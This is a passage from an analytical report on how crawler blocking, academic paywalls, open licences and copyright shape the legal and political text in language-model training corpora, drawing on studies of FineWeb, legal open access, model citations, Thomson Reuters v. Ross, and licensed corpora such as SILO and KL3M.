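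Dow Jones's approved list includes three OpenAI crawlers because its parent company has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had already found in 2025 that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and refused other popular ones. Anyone counting only GPTBot blocks would class these papers as open, even though they block most other AI companies.

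### Applying the formula to a real corpus

Blocking CCBot keeps a site's text out of Common Crawl, as Lawenda's Slovak sample confirmed. It is harder to show whether enough sites have blocked it to change the mix of a corpus.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a change in FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl. Hyperpartisan sites supplied 27.7% of the tokens in 2020. The formula can estimate how far blocking alone would raise that share if the blocking rates from the audience score apply. Those rates are about 7.15% for hyperpartisan sites (the midpoint of left and right) and 18.5% for all others.

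- Hyperpartisan text that remains: 27.7 × (1 − 0.0715) = 25.7
- Other text that remains: 72.3 × (1 − 0.185) = 58.9
- New hyperpartisan share: 25.7 / (25.7 + 58.9) = 30.4%

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observed a share of 31.0% in 2025, so blocking at these rates would account for 2.7 points of a 3.3-point rise. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that blocking caused the rise.

The blocking rates are percentages of domains, but the shares are percentages of tokens, so the calculation assumes that the sites that block hold the same share of text as of domains. If the balanced sites that block held 30% of balanced text instead of 18.5%, the formula would give 33.7%, so the close match depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. The calculation also uses blocks of GPTBot, although CCBot collected FineWeb's pages. This probably matters less, because by 2025 CCBot was blocked by 9.5%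 of the top million sites, compared with 10.6% for GPTBot.

It is also unclear what the 27.7% is a percentage of. Hyperpartisan sites can hardly supply more than a quarter of all English web text, so the figure is presumably their share of the text from sites that have an audience score. The calculation depends on this reading, because it treats all the remaining text as balanced. Finally, a comparison of 2020 with 2025 includes more than three years before sites began to block AI crawlers in large numbers. Partisan sites may have published more between 2020 and 2025, or Common Crawl may have changed which pages it visits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti introduce their figures "without inferring causation".

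The formula fits a second set of their figures less well. They report, apparently using MBFC's ratings, that hyperpartisan outlets on the right went from 19.3% to 24.8% of tokens between 2020 and 2025, and those on the left from 18.9% to 22.4%. If right-leaning outlets withdrew 4.1% of their text, left-leaning outlets 19.6% and all other outlets 58.0%, the formula predicts shares of 31.0% for the right and 25.5% for the left. The observed increases were about half as large as predicted. Part of the error may come from the 58.0% rate, because outlets with a mild lean probably block less often than neutral ones.

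In their discussion section, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give much larger increases. Comparing the periods before and after 2023, they report a rise of 54.6% for hyperpartisan domains on the left and 43.5% for those on the right, and a fall of 11.3% for balanced domains. A rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is a relative increase of only 12%, and it implies a fall of less than 5% for everything else.

The figures are also inconsistent, since the right gained more by MBFC's ratings but the left gained more in the comparison around 2023. Different scales and periods could explain some of this, but the paper doesn't reconcile the numbers. Blocking at the audience-score rates could not have produced the larger increases, because even if no hyperpartisan sites had blocked, their share would have risen by only about 15%. The 12% increase is the safest of these figures to use.

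Text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of FineWeb's tokens. The formula gives the same result if 48.3% of that text disappeared (the rate at which reputable outlets blocked CCBot in May 2025), along with 9.5% of all other text. This calculation also treats percentages of sites as percentages of text.

The starting figure is also surprisingly low. In a 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues attributed at least 11.5% of the tokens in three similar corpora to news and periodicals. The difference may be because highly rated outlets supply only a small part of all news text, or because the two teams counted differently.

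An extra three points of hyperpartisan text could matter more for some subjects than others. The pairing of "Supreme" and "Court" is among the most typical of text from sites with strongly Republican audiences. The words that appear unusually often in the same sentence as "immigrant" include "detention" on left-leaning sites and "illegal" on right-leaning ones. As balanced sites block crawlers, a corpus contains relatively more of both ways of writing about immigration and less of the balanced sites' wording.

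### How far to trust the ratings

Nearly all of these comparisons between outlets depend on MBFC. Ruiz Iglesias, Witte Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, urge academics to abandon it. They argue that its data present the outcome of political processes, including campaigns to discredit the press, as fact. If they are right, an outlet's low rating may partly reflect how hard its opponents have attacked it. Studies that use the same ratings would also share their errors, so agreement among those studies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

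Research on NewsGuard, a rival rating service, is more reassuring, though it supports MBFC only indirectly. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025) describes an analysis that found no evidence of such a bias in how NewsGuard selects or grades American outlets. According to ScienceBlog, earlier research found that NewsGuard's ratings consistently match those of other fact-checking organisations.

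The same researchers warned that a simple division into trustworthy and untrustworthy sites is sensitive to changes in the database. The comparison by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues uses such a division and leaves out the outlets in between, although about 35% of the 8,082 rated domains in a 2026 study of AI search have a middling factual rating. Among outlets with mixed ratings, 8.4% block GPTBot, which suggests that this middle group behaves much more like the lowest-rated outlets than the highest-rated ones.

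The audience score provides a check on MBFC's ratings because it doesn't depend on reviewers' judgement of content. By audience score, balanced sites block GPTBot about two and a half times as often as hyperpartisan ones. By MBFC's ratings, neutral outlets block it fourteen times as often as right-leaning ones. It seems safe to conclude that sites near the political centre block GPTBot more often, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how sites are classified. The audience score also has limits, since it reflects American Twitter users and dates from 2018.

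Popularity also explains some of the difference. Lawenda found that popular sites opted out at a higher rate, even after he accounted for their country and web platform. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that, within roughly the top 10,000 sites, the reputable and misinformation outlets that blocked AI crawlers had a similar spread of ranks, and that the two groups diverged only further down. Of the 14 misinformation sites they could reach in the top 10,000, four blocked at least one AI crawler, a much higher rate than for misinformation sites in general. Popularity helps explain why an outlet blocks, but it matters less for the corpus, which loses the text whatever the reason.

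### Outlets, tokens and filters

Counting outlets probably understates how much text is missing, because large sites block more often. Of the thousand most visited websites, 25.2% block GPTBot, well above the rate for the top million. For news, the understatement may be modest. In the 2024 audit, complete refusals covered nearly 45% of the news text on the largest sites, not far from the share of reputable outlets blocking GPTBot by then.

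Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, tracked the average MBFC rating of the sites that remained open to each AI company. They used the 8,082 domains with MBFC ratings and weighted each by its search traffic in 2022, before the wave of blocking, so larger sites counted for more. Their study covers crawlers that fetch pages for AI search and leaves out GPTBot, so it is only an analogy for training corpora.

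As outlets blocked the crawlers for ChatGPT and Perplexity, the group of sites still open to those services became less factual and more right-leaning on average. This is the direction the unweighted counts would suggest. But the group open to Google's Gemini hardly changed on either measure, even though more outlets had blocked Gemini than any other service (2,871 by December 2025).

Most refusals of Gemini used Google-Extended, which Google says governs both training and the pages Gemini consults for its answers. Gemini is therefore the closest case to a training opt-out, and thousands of selective refusals left its weighted average almost unchanged, possibly because a few very large sites dominate that average. Traffic is also a poor guide to how much text a site holds.

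Filters could weaken the effect further if developers remove misinformation sites that allow crawling. The rise in hyperpartisan text remained in FineWeb after its standard cleaning, but that cleaning mostly removes duplicates and page clutter, and a developer could choose stricter filters.

FineWeb-Edu is a stricter selection from FineWeb that keeps only pages scored as educational using a language model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the tokens collected for it before 2024 came from sites that were blocking Common Crawl by August 2025. Another team removed only 8% of FineWeb-Edu based on opt-outs in January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figure is probably higher partly because they sampled only popular sites.

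Despite this large withdrawal, newer crawls show no decline in educational quality. In a sample of 10,000 snippets from each FineWeb release since 2015, the share scoring high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. This is good evidence against a general decline in the quality of web text, but it is weak evidence about political balance, because a campaign group's clear explanation of a bill could score highly while presenting only one side.

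Filtering out conspiracy sites doesn't restore newspaper investigations that the crawler never collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers adjust their sampling to make up for unequal blocking. In the formula, this means multiplying each source type's weight by 1 / (1 − *b*ᵢ). With the audience-score rates, a developer would count each remaining balanced page about 1.23 times and each remaining hyperpartisan page about 1.08 times, which brings the hyperpartisan share back to 27.7%. The correction works only if the balanced sites that still allow crawling resemble the ones that block it. Giving more weight to a free local news site can make up for the missing volume of text about a bill, but that site may not have a reporter who covers the legislature.

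## Paywalled scholarship on law and policy

Scholarly publishers were charging for access long before AI crawlers existed, whereas news sites mostly put up their barriers after 2023. About half of recent work in the social sciences, which include law and politics in most statistics, is closed to readers without a subscription. Most American law reviews, however, are free online. The treatises and commentaries that practising lawyers use are the most tightly closed legal writing.

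All of this is evidence that barriers affect some sources more than others, but not that they skew the views models absorb. Nobody seems to have tested whether the views in open scholarship on law or policy differ from those in paywalled scholarship.

### Open shares by field and country

Librarians classify open access by route. An article is gold if the publisher makes the final version free immediately, green if the author posts a copy in an online archive, and bronze if the publisher lets people read it for free but doesn't grant an open licence. Diamond journals charge neither readers nor authors. Hybrid journals charge for subscriptions but make individual articles open, usually for a fee.

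Three recent counts measure the share of social science publications that are open access. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2024* (2025) covers publications with at least one author in France. Herb's *Snapshot 2024* (2025) covers worldwide output in the bibliographic database OpenAlex. The third count is *Open Access Uptake by Discipline* from STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, which also gives a figure for all fields in *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*.

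| Count | What it covers | Social sciences | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Ministry of Higher Education and Research | French publications of 2023, all routes | 52% | 67% |
| *Snapshot 2024* | World output of 2024, including books, all routes | 41% | 43% |
| STM | World articles of 2025, gold only | about 45% | 44% |

STM's figure of 45% includes the humanities. It is the product of the share of these articles for which publishers offered gold access (about 84%) and the share of those offers that authors accepted (54%). STM also counts open articles in hybrid journals as gold.

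The French figures would probably be a little lower under the current method. The ministry's next edition, *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), gives an overall rate of 62%. It attributes the apparent fall to a change in the underlying data that lowered the figures for every year, and concludes that openness has been flat since 2022.

The openness of social science varies widely by country. In France it was the least open of ten disciplines, but in Argentina, *Acceso abierto en Argentina* (2024) found that half of the articles in the social sciences and humanities from 2014 to 2021 were gold, against 28% in the next most open area. The number of closed articles can also rise while their share falls. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that closed articles grew by 112% between 2003 and 2022, while gold articles grew far faster.

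None of these counts separates law from political science, public administration or economics. The closest figure for law covers French doctoral theses. Of those defended in 2023, 76% are open overall, compared with less than 50% in law and more than 90% in mathematics.

The databases may also miss much of the free legal literature. The French count includes only publications with a DOI, a permanent identifier that small journals may not register. *Open Access in Legal Scholarship*, from the German information site open-access.network, cites a 2019 check of the main directory of open-access journals. The directory assigned 11 law journals to the German-speaking countries, three of them wrongly, and left out another 39 online law journals.

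### From law reviews to commentaries

The law professor in the opening example published in a subscription-only law review, which would now be unusual in the United States. Beatty examined 648 law journals in *Open Access without Open Access Values* (2023) and found that most had free volumes online. According to Colorado Lawyer's *Finding Open Access Legal Scholarship* (2023), 88% of the journals offered a recent volume free in 2019, and more than half had their entire run online.

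Those figures are probably too low now. Only 3% of the *Denver Law Review* was online in 2019, but by 2023 its full hundred-year run was. The main gap is in recent articles, because some publishers hold them back for a year or two to protect print subscriptions.

Free articles are not always open to crawlers. In 2019, 111 of 136 law-school archives ran on the Digital Commons platform. A law school staff member writing for Legal Tech Monitor (2025) had the impression that Digital Commons does little to stop scrapers. But in a sales pitch, SSRN, the main archive for legal working papers, promoted its use of Cloudflare to keep them out. Elsevier owns both. If this one person's account is right, a crawler could collect the published version of an article from a law school's archive but not the draft from SSRN.

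TaxProf Blog's *SSRN Has Not Jumped the Shark* (2026) quotes Stephen Bainbridge, a UCLA law professor whose law library had warned that SSRN would stop taking already-published papers and book chapters after July 2026. Bainbridge expected this to make open access to his own publications more difficult. Authors at American law schools usually have another free archive, but a political scientist whose article is in a subscription journal may not.

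Canadian law professors publish in a more mixed set of journals. Rogers-Butterworth and Moreau (2026), in *Modernizing Legal Scholarship*, examined 384 journals that published work by members of six law faculties. Hybrid journals were the most common, followed by diamond journals, and many were closed. In a hybrid journal, an article is usually open because a funder or university paid for it, so the open articles are not a random sample of the journal.

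Books for practitioners are much harder to access. In *Redefining Open Access for the Legal Information Market* (2006), Milles argued that campaigners for free law reviews were overlooking the real problem for law libraries, the rapidly rising price of commercial works for practising lawyers.

Commentaries are central to German legal writing. They go through a statute section by section and record how courts and scholars have read each provision. Fischer (2023), in *Das Publikationsregime der deutschen Rechtswissenschaften*, lists commentaries, handbooks and monographs among the field's main genres, and notes its low rate of open access and publishers' business model of selling access to databases.

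Some German publishers have made part of their lists open access. As of October 2024, Nomos had 275 open-access books and Mohr Siebeck had 204. C. H. Beck, the dominant law publisher, had made one constitutional commentary free to read. The first commentary under an open licence, which covers open licences themselves, probably appeared only in 2024.

### Free to read and free to reuse

Most free law reviews are not fully open access. Beatty found that open licences and clear reuse policies were absent, and in a later talk described American journals as widely available without paywalls but very rarely licensed for reuse. Of 59 free online law journals in the German-speaking countries in 2022, open-access.network counts 16 with an open licence, 15 with a more restrictive one and 28 that are only free to read.

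The amount of legal scholarship in a corpus may therefore depend more on the developer's rule for including text than on paywalls. A developer who takes whatever a crawler can fetch could collect most American law reviews and all 59 of the German-language journals, while one who requires an open licence would keep 16 of those journals and very little from the American reviews.

Such a rule would probably exclude a larger share of open work in law than in medicine. *Snapshot 2024* reports that bronze articles, which are free to read but lack an open licence, make up 16% of open work in the social sciences and 10% in the health sciences.

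Open licences also differ in what they allow. The CC BY licence from Creative Commons, which writes the standard licences, permits any reuse, including commercial reuse, as long as the user credits the author. Adding NC forbids commercial use, and adding ND forbids sharing altered versions. Decker, who leads on open access for the British Academy of Management, accepts that open-access licences clearly allow machine learning but argues that scholars chose them to reach human readers, not to supply AI companies with free training data.

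Some authors are now choosing licences with AI in mind. SSRN plans to let authors pick CC BY, CC BY-NC, CC BY-NC-ND or no Creative Commons licence at all. Bainbridge intends to choose the most restrictive option, hoping to limit training on his work, though he recognises that AI companies claim fair use.

If many scholars who object to AI training also chose licences that bar commercial reuse, a corpus restricted to commercially reusable text would exclude their work and keep that of scholars who don't object. On the law of AI and copyright, licence choices would then directly affect which arguments the corpus contains. This is only a possibility so far, since nobody has counted how many authors make this choice or what they argue.

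### Whether open and closed work argue differently

Suppose a fraction *c* of the articles on a proposed reform are paywalled, and that a share *a* of the open articles and a share *b* of the paywalled ones support the reform. The share of all articles that support it is then (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*. A reader with only the open articles sees *a*, which differs from the overall share by *c*(*a* − *b*).

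If half the literature is closed and open articles are ten points more favourable, the open half overstates overall support by five points. If open and closed articles are equally favourable, losing every closed article doesn't change the balance, although it may remove particular arguments.

The open-access counts provide estimates of *c*, but there appears to be no estimate of *a* − *b* for law and policy, so any predicted lean is a guess. A researcher could estimate *a* − *b* by collecting articles on one dispute, such as how far courts should defer to regulators, recording which side each takes, and comparing open with closed articles from the same country and year.

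There is better evidence that different kinds of scholars write open and closed work. Funders and universities increasingly require open access, so funded projects are probably more common among open articles. Publishing fees make open access harder for scholars with little money. For *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues interviewed a dean at a South African university who put the cost of publishing one open article in a leading journal at about 40,000 rand, compared with a government subsidy of 18,000 rand per published paper.

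Freely available legal writing can also differ from paywalled work in subject. Of the eight German legal blogs that open-access.network lists as important examples, five cover constitutional, environmental or other public law, or international law and human rights. Only one, on antitrust, is mainly about business. Open textbooks have also made most of their progress in public law. A model trained on this material might absorb more German law on fundamental rights than on commercial contracts, but this gap in coverage need not favour either side of a dispute.

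Ibrahim and colleagues also come closest to measuring a difference in content. They used OpenAlex, which records whether each of more than 250 million articles is open, and placed articles in a space where similar topics lie close together. They then measured how widely each paper's references are spread across that space.

Papers that cited mostly open work drew on a narrower range of topics. The range was widest for papers whose references were 92% to 96% paywalled, and slightly narrower above that. Researchers in the Global South, who have fewer subscriptions, cited paywalled work less often (61% of references, versus 66% in the Global North).

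This is a correlation, and differences between fields could explain some of it, because some fields are both more open and more specialised than others. It also applies only loosely to language models. A person writes from a few dozen articles, whereas a model trains on millions, so a corpus of open articles could cover a wide range of topics even if every reference list in it were narrow. A wide range of topics also doesn't indicate balance, since ten articles on ten subjects can all share one political assumption.

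An indirect effect on models is more plausible. The same researchers surveyed 376 academics in 76 countries about the effects of paywalls. Between 37% and 38% had narrowed a literature review, and about a third had submitted papers without citing work they knew to be relevant. Open articles by these academics may therefore omit arguments from paywalled work, and a model trained on them would have the same gap even if its developer collected every open article.

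### What models cite from memory

The evidence so far concerns what is available to train on. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, studied what models produce. He asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, without web search, for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI. One version of the request was for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and another for the most significant recent advances.

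Naser looked up the models' 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and confirmed that 40,529 existed. Of the confirmed references, between 77.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 91.8% (GPT-5-mini) were open access. Naser puts the open share of the published literature at 50% to 55%. At the midpoint of that range, the models were three to ten times as likely to cite a given open paper as a given closed one.

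Fame could explain much of this. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for the four fields are between 50 and 100. This is partly because the prompts asked for important papers. If very famous papers are more often free than ordinary ones, a list of famous papers will be mostly open whatever the model trained on. Naser reports both patterns but doesn't compare open and closed papers with the same number of citations, which would help show whether access matters apart from fame.

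Research on law reviews allows a rough estimate of how much an ordinary citation advantage could favor open articles. Donovan, Watson and Osborne found in *The Open Access Advantage for American Law Reviews* that open articles receive 53% more citations. If half of all articles were open and had that advantage, they would receive about 60% of all citations (1.53 / 2.53). A model that cited papers in proportion to their citations would then produce a list that was about 60% open, well below Naser's figures.

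In higher-tier law journals the advantage is only 11.4%, which would bring the list to 53%. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) found that the advantage dropped markedly in the social sciences over the decade.

Still, an average advantage is a poor guide to the few papers with a thousand citations. In AI, authors post most of the famous papers on free archives, and publishers sometimes make articles free after a delay. Fame probably explains part of the excess, and perhaps most of it.

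The open-access figures may also partly reflect the study's design. In some prompts, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose five. The fabrication rate was 74.1% when he asked for recent work and 55.0% when he asked for classics, yet only 41.7% of all 69,557 references failed the check. Because the overall rate is lower than both of the others, the total presumably includes choices from the supplied lists, where fabrication would be rare. If so, the open-access figures depend partly on which papers were on the lists, and the paper gives no separate figure for references recalled purely from memory.

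Fabrication rates offer some independent evidence that access matters. Across four fields, models invented references least often in AI research (26.6%), where most work is free online, and most often in structural engineering (50.1%), which relies on subscription journals. But AI research is also discussed much more widely on the web, and four fields are too few to separate the effect of access from that of discussion.

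None of the four fields is law or a social science, and Naser warns against extending the results to those subjects. He tested small and mid-tier models but not the strongest ones. A preference for open work would also have less effect on American legal scholarship, where most journal articles are already free. A reference shows only that a model can name a paper, since the model may have learned the title from other papers' reference lists without being trained on the argument.

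### One question in two literatures

Much of the American writing on whether a company breaks the law when its crawler ignores a robots.txt file is free to read. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports in *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) that scholars have recently argued violators may be liable under contract and tort law.

The non-profit Authors Alliance disagrees in *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026), arguing that treating such instructions as enforceable barriers would let private site owners override fair use and the right to use facts. The contract-law study *Putting GenAI on Notice* is also free to read and concludes that ignoring the file is not clearly illegal.

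A model trained only on this open material would be exposed to arguments for and against liability, but not to the subscription treatises that practising lawyers use to look up how contract, tort and copyright claims fit together. What it learns about the dispute might be weighted toward the views of those with a reason to publish for free, which here include a law firm seeking clients and a group campaigning for fair use. Because these two argue for different positions, a larger share of advocacy in the training data need not bias the model toward one side.

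In Germany the same question depends on whether the file is a valid machine-readable reservation of rights under the copyright statute. A model could learn from court decisions where they are free, and from blogs and open textbooks. But most of the blogs and open textbooks deal with public law, and the only openly licensed commentary is about Creative Commons licences.

The standard commentaries on the German copyright statute are mostly not freely available. German lawyers use them to find out which reading prevails and which is a minority view. A model trained without them might reproduce every argument about robots.txt and still misstate how much support each has, for instance by giving a blog post the same weight as the reading most courts follow. It might also draw instead on American material about fair use, a doctrine German law doesn't have.

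Nothing in the open literature shows whether that mistake would favour publishers or AI developers. To find out, someone with a subscription would have to read the commentaries on this provision and record which side each takes.

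## Statutes, court decisions and openly licensed corpora

The commentaries on the German copyright statute are closed, but copyright doesn't cover the statute itself or the court decisions that interpret it. Many countries also exclude primary law (statutes, regulations and court decisions) from copyright. A developer who leaves out everything under copyright loses most newspapers, recent books and legal commentary, but can keep nearly all of American law. The resulting corpus can contain a far larger share of law than an ordinary one.

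### Free of copyright, but hard to collect

Two American rules exempt official text from copyright. One covers works that federal employees write as part of their duties. The other, the "government edicts" doctrine, covers statutes, judicial decisions and administrative rulings. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, used both rules to choose sources for a corpus of 132 million documents. They note that many other countries exempt less official text. The UK, for example, keeps many official works under Crown copyright or releases them only under licence.

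An annotated code contains statutes with notes on the cases that applied each section. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia had no copyright in the annotations to its official code because the legislature was their legal author, even though a private publisher had drafted them. A publisher still owns the copyright in annotations it writes for its own edition.

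Private bodies write building standards that legislatures later adopt as law. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the company UpCodes probably made fair use of such standards by publishing them, according to an article on Xira.

Court records are public but often cost money. PACER, the US federal courts' online system, has long charged ten cents a page for most filings, though not for judges' opinions. The non-profit Free Law Project runs the RECAP archive, which collects documents its users have bought from PACER. KL3M takes court documents from RECAP, so the filings it includes depend partly on which ones those users bought. This probably favours well-known cases.

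Limits on bulk downloading affect a corpus more than the price of a single document does. Until 2024, the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's scan of American court decisions, limited most users to downloading 500 cases a day from most states under a deal with the company that paid for the scanning. In Canada, the free database CanLII sued Caseway, an AI company, in 2024, alleging that it had copied the database's collection in bulk. BAILII, which publishes British and Irish judgments for free, doesn't allow bulk downloading. The UK's National Archives publishes judgments under an Open Justice Licence, which requires separate permission for computational analysis.

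The British restrictions have affected what openly licensed corpora contain. KL3M includes UK legislation but lists no British court decisions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger corpus that includes the record of UK parliamentary debates but takes its case law from two American collections. A model trained on either corpus could learn what Parliament said or enacted without learning how British judges have interpreted it.

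Governments also keep some decisions out of public view to protect privacy. The US government, for example, withholds decisions on immigration applications and disability benefits, as Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pile of Law*. German courts remove identifying details from the judgments they publish, and they publish only a small fraction of lower-court decisions. Even a corpus of everything the state has released therefore underrepresents many routine decisions about individuals.

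### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Commercial databases such as Westlaw sell court decisions that are free of copyright together with copyrighted editorial material. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, employs editors who write headnotes, which are short statements of each point of law in a decision. The editors generally follow the court's wording and aim for no more than 800 characters per headnote. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises.

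Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million court decisions. To train it, Ross hired a contractor that wrote roughly 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often passages Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

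Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) revised his 2023 opinion and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying wasn't fair use. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw.

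Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, because an accurate one-sentence statement of a legal rule leaves an editor little choice of wording. But for the 2,243 headnotes in dispute, the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed clearly from the court's own words.

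Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court takes only a small fraction of such cases.

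The ruling leaves developers free to use the court decisions, because Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in them. Its effect on large language models is less clear. Ross's system returned existing passages without generating new text, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. But copyright lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

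The ruling adds a legal barrier for corpus builders to the paywall that already kept most headnotes off the open web. A model trained without headnotes still gets the full decisions, but it has to infer which sentences in a long opinion state the rule. Its training data also lacks the warnings that commercial databases attach to decisions that later courts have overruled.

### What the legal corpora contain

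Ordinary web crawls contain little law. *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) searched mC4, a multilingual corpus from Common Crawl, for legal citations such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8". Only about one page in a thousand qualified, making up 106 GB of 27 TB, or about 0.4% of the text by size. This estimate is rough because the filter misses legal writing that cites no provisions, and the team checked its accuracy on just 20 pages in each of five languages.

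Much of the law in training data therefore comes from collections that developers add on purpose. The Pile of Law, which focuses on the United States, holds about 256 GB of English text from 35 sources, including court decisions and filings, statutes, regulations, contracts, agency publications and casebooks.

MultiLegalPile is larger, at 689 GB in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions. It combines the Pile of Law (292 GB in its updated version), EU legal documents (179 GB), texts from national sources (112 GB) and the legal pages from mC4. English still accounts for more than half of the words. More than half of the corpus is case law, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to good public access to rulings, especially in common-law countries. Contracts may be the most common kind of legal text, but they make up less than 10% of the corpus because companies rarely publish them.

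KL3M is even more American. Of the 15 sources in its legal assessment, 13 are American, and the other two are UK legislation and the EU's official journal. Its strict licensing rule excludes Wikipedia, whose licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. It uses the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, whose copyright has expired, instead of a recent one. Bommarito and colleagues argue that the 1910 edition contains definitions that have been stable for centuries, but this is true of only some legal terms.

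The Common Pile accepts more licences, and its 30 sources include code, scientific papers, old books, Wikipedia and open textbooks. Its official texts include US government publications, federal regulatory documents and British parliamentary debates. The case law consists of 40 million pages from the Caselaw Access Project and 900,000 decisions from CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database. American patents are the second-largest source in the corpus. Patents are legal documents, but they mostly describe inventions and contain little about how a country should be governed.

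### More law in a smaller corpus

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of how licensing changes law's share of a training corpus. The researchers built a corpus in three layers: public-domain text, then permissively licensed software and related text, then text that requires attribution. They compared these layers with the Pile, a mixed corpus from 2020 that includes much copyrighted material.

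| Corpus | Total tokens | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| SILO, public domain only | 31.4 billion | 86.2% |
| SILO, with permissively licensed software added | 99.6 billion | 27.2% |
| SILO, with attribution licences added | 228.3 billion | 11.9% |
| The Pile | 331.9 billion | 9.3% |

The 86% figure is correct, but it is easy to misread. The public-domain layer holds slightly less legal text than the Pile does, at 27.1 billion tokens against 30.8 billion. Law's share is nine times as high because almost everything else is missing. In the formula for a source's share, *s* × *r* / *R*, law starts at 9.3% and keeps about 88% of its volume while the corpus as a whole keeps only 9.5%, which gives 86%. (This treats the public-domain layer as what is left of the Pile, although the two corpora have different sources.)

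The label "legal" also covers patents and some other government documents. The training mix differed slightly from the corpus because Min and colleagues tripled the weight of any material that made up less than 5% of it. If they applied that rule by subject, science and news got the extra weight, and law made up about 79% of the mix.

Later corpora show that a high share of law isn't inevitable. KL3M does resemble SILO's public-domain layer, since Kandpal and colleagues describe it as almost entirely government documents. But *The German Commons* (Akiki and Potthast, 2025) contains 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, and only 1.94% of them are legal, even though Germany's statutes and judgments are also free of copyright. The difference probably reflects how many decisions German courts publish, how much other open text the compilers found and what they counted as legal.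 In English, the Common Pile also depends much less on official text than KL3M because it draws on a broad range of sources.

Removing sites that have opted out raises law's share of a corpus far less than requiring open licences does. Filtering educational web pages by their robots.txt files removed about 8% of the text. If law made up 0.4% of a corpus and none of it was removed, its share would rise only to about 0.43%. The large increase therefore applies mainly to developers who insist on public-domain or openly licensed text.

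Changing the training mix affected what SILO's models could do. Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They compared SILO's models with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile.

| Test text | Public domain only | All three layers | Pythia |
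|---|---|---|---|
| American court decisions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| News | 34.0 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Philosophy papers | 31.7 | 15.0 | 12.7 |

The public-domain model predicted court decisions slightly better than Pythia but predicted news much worse. Part of the gap in news comes from training on less text, as this model trained on 60 billion tokens and the three-layer model on 350 billion. The three-layer model is therefore the fairer comparison with Pythia, but it still predicted news poorly, and news made up just 0.1% of its corpus.

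To compare several corpora on equal terms, Kandpal and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model on 28 billion tokens from each one. The model trained on their filtered version of the Common Pile beat the one trained on KL3M on every benchmark. A larger model trained on the Common Pile performed about as well as older models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. A developer can therefore train a useful model on open text alone if the text is varied enough.

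These experiments are direct evidence that licensing rules change a corpus and that this affects a model's abilities, but they don't test its stances. How well a model predicts newspaper prose or court decisions doesn't determine whether it will summarize a bill fairly.

### Whether official text is neutral

A model trained mainly on public-domain text would learn how legislatures draft laws, how agencies justify their rules and how judges reason, but that text would contain little recent criticism from outside those institutions. In SILO's public-domain layer, out-of-copyright books made up 9.3% of the text, science 3.8% (partly abstracts) and news 0.7%. Modern scholarship comparing different countries' laws would be especially scarce, because most of it is under copyright and most of the official text is American.

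Official text contains disagreement. Judges set out the losing side's arguments and write dissents, parliamentary records include the opposition's arguments, and court filings contain each party's case. For the imagined bill on regulators' powers, court decisions about the limits of those powers could supply a model with strong arguments on both sides.

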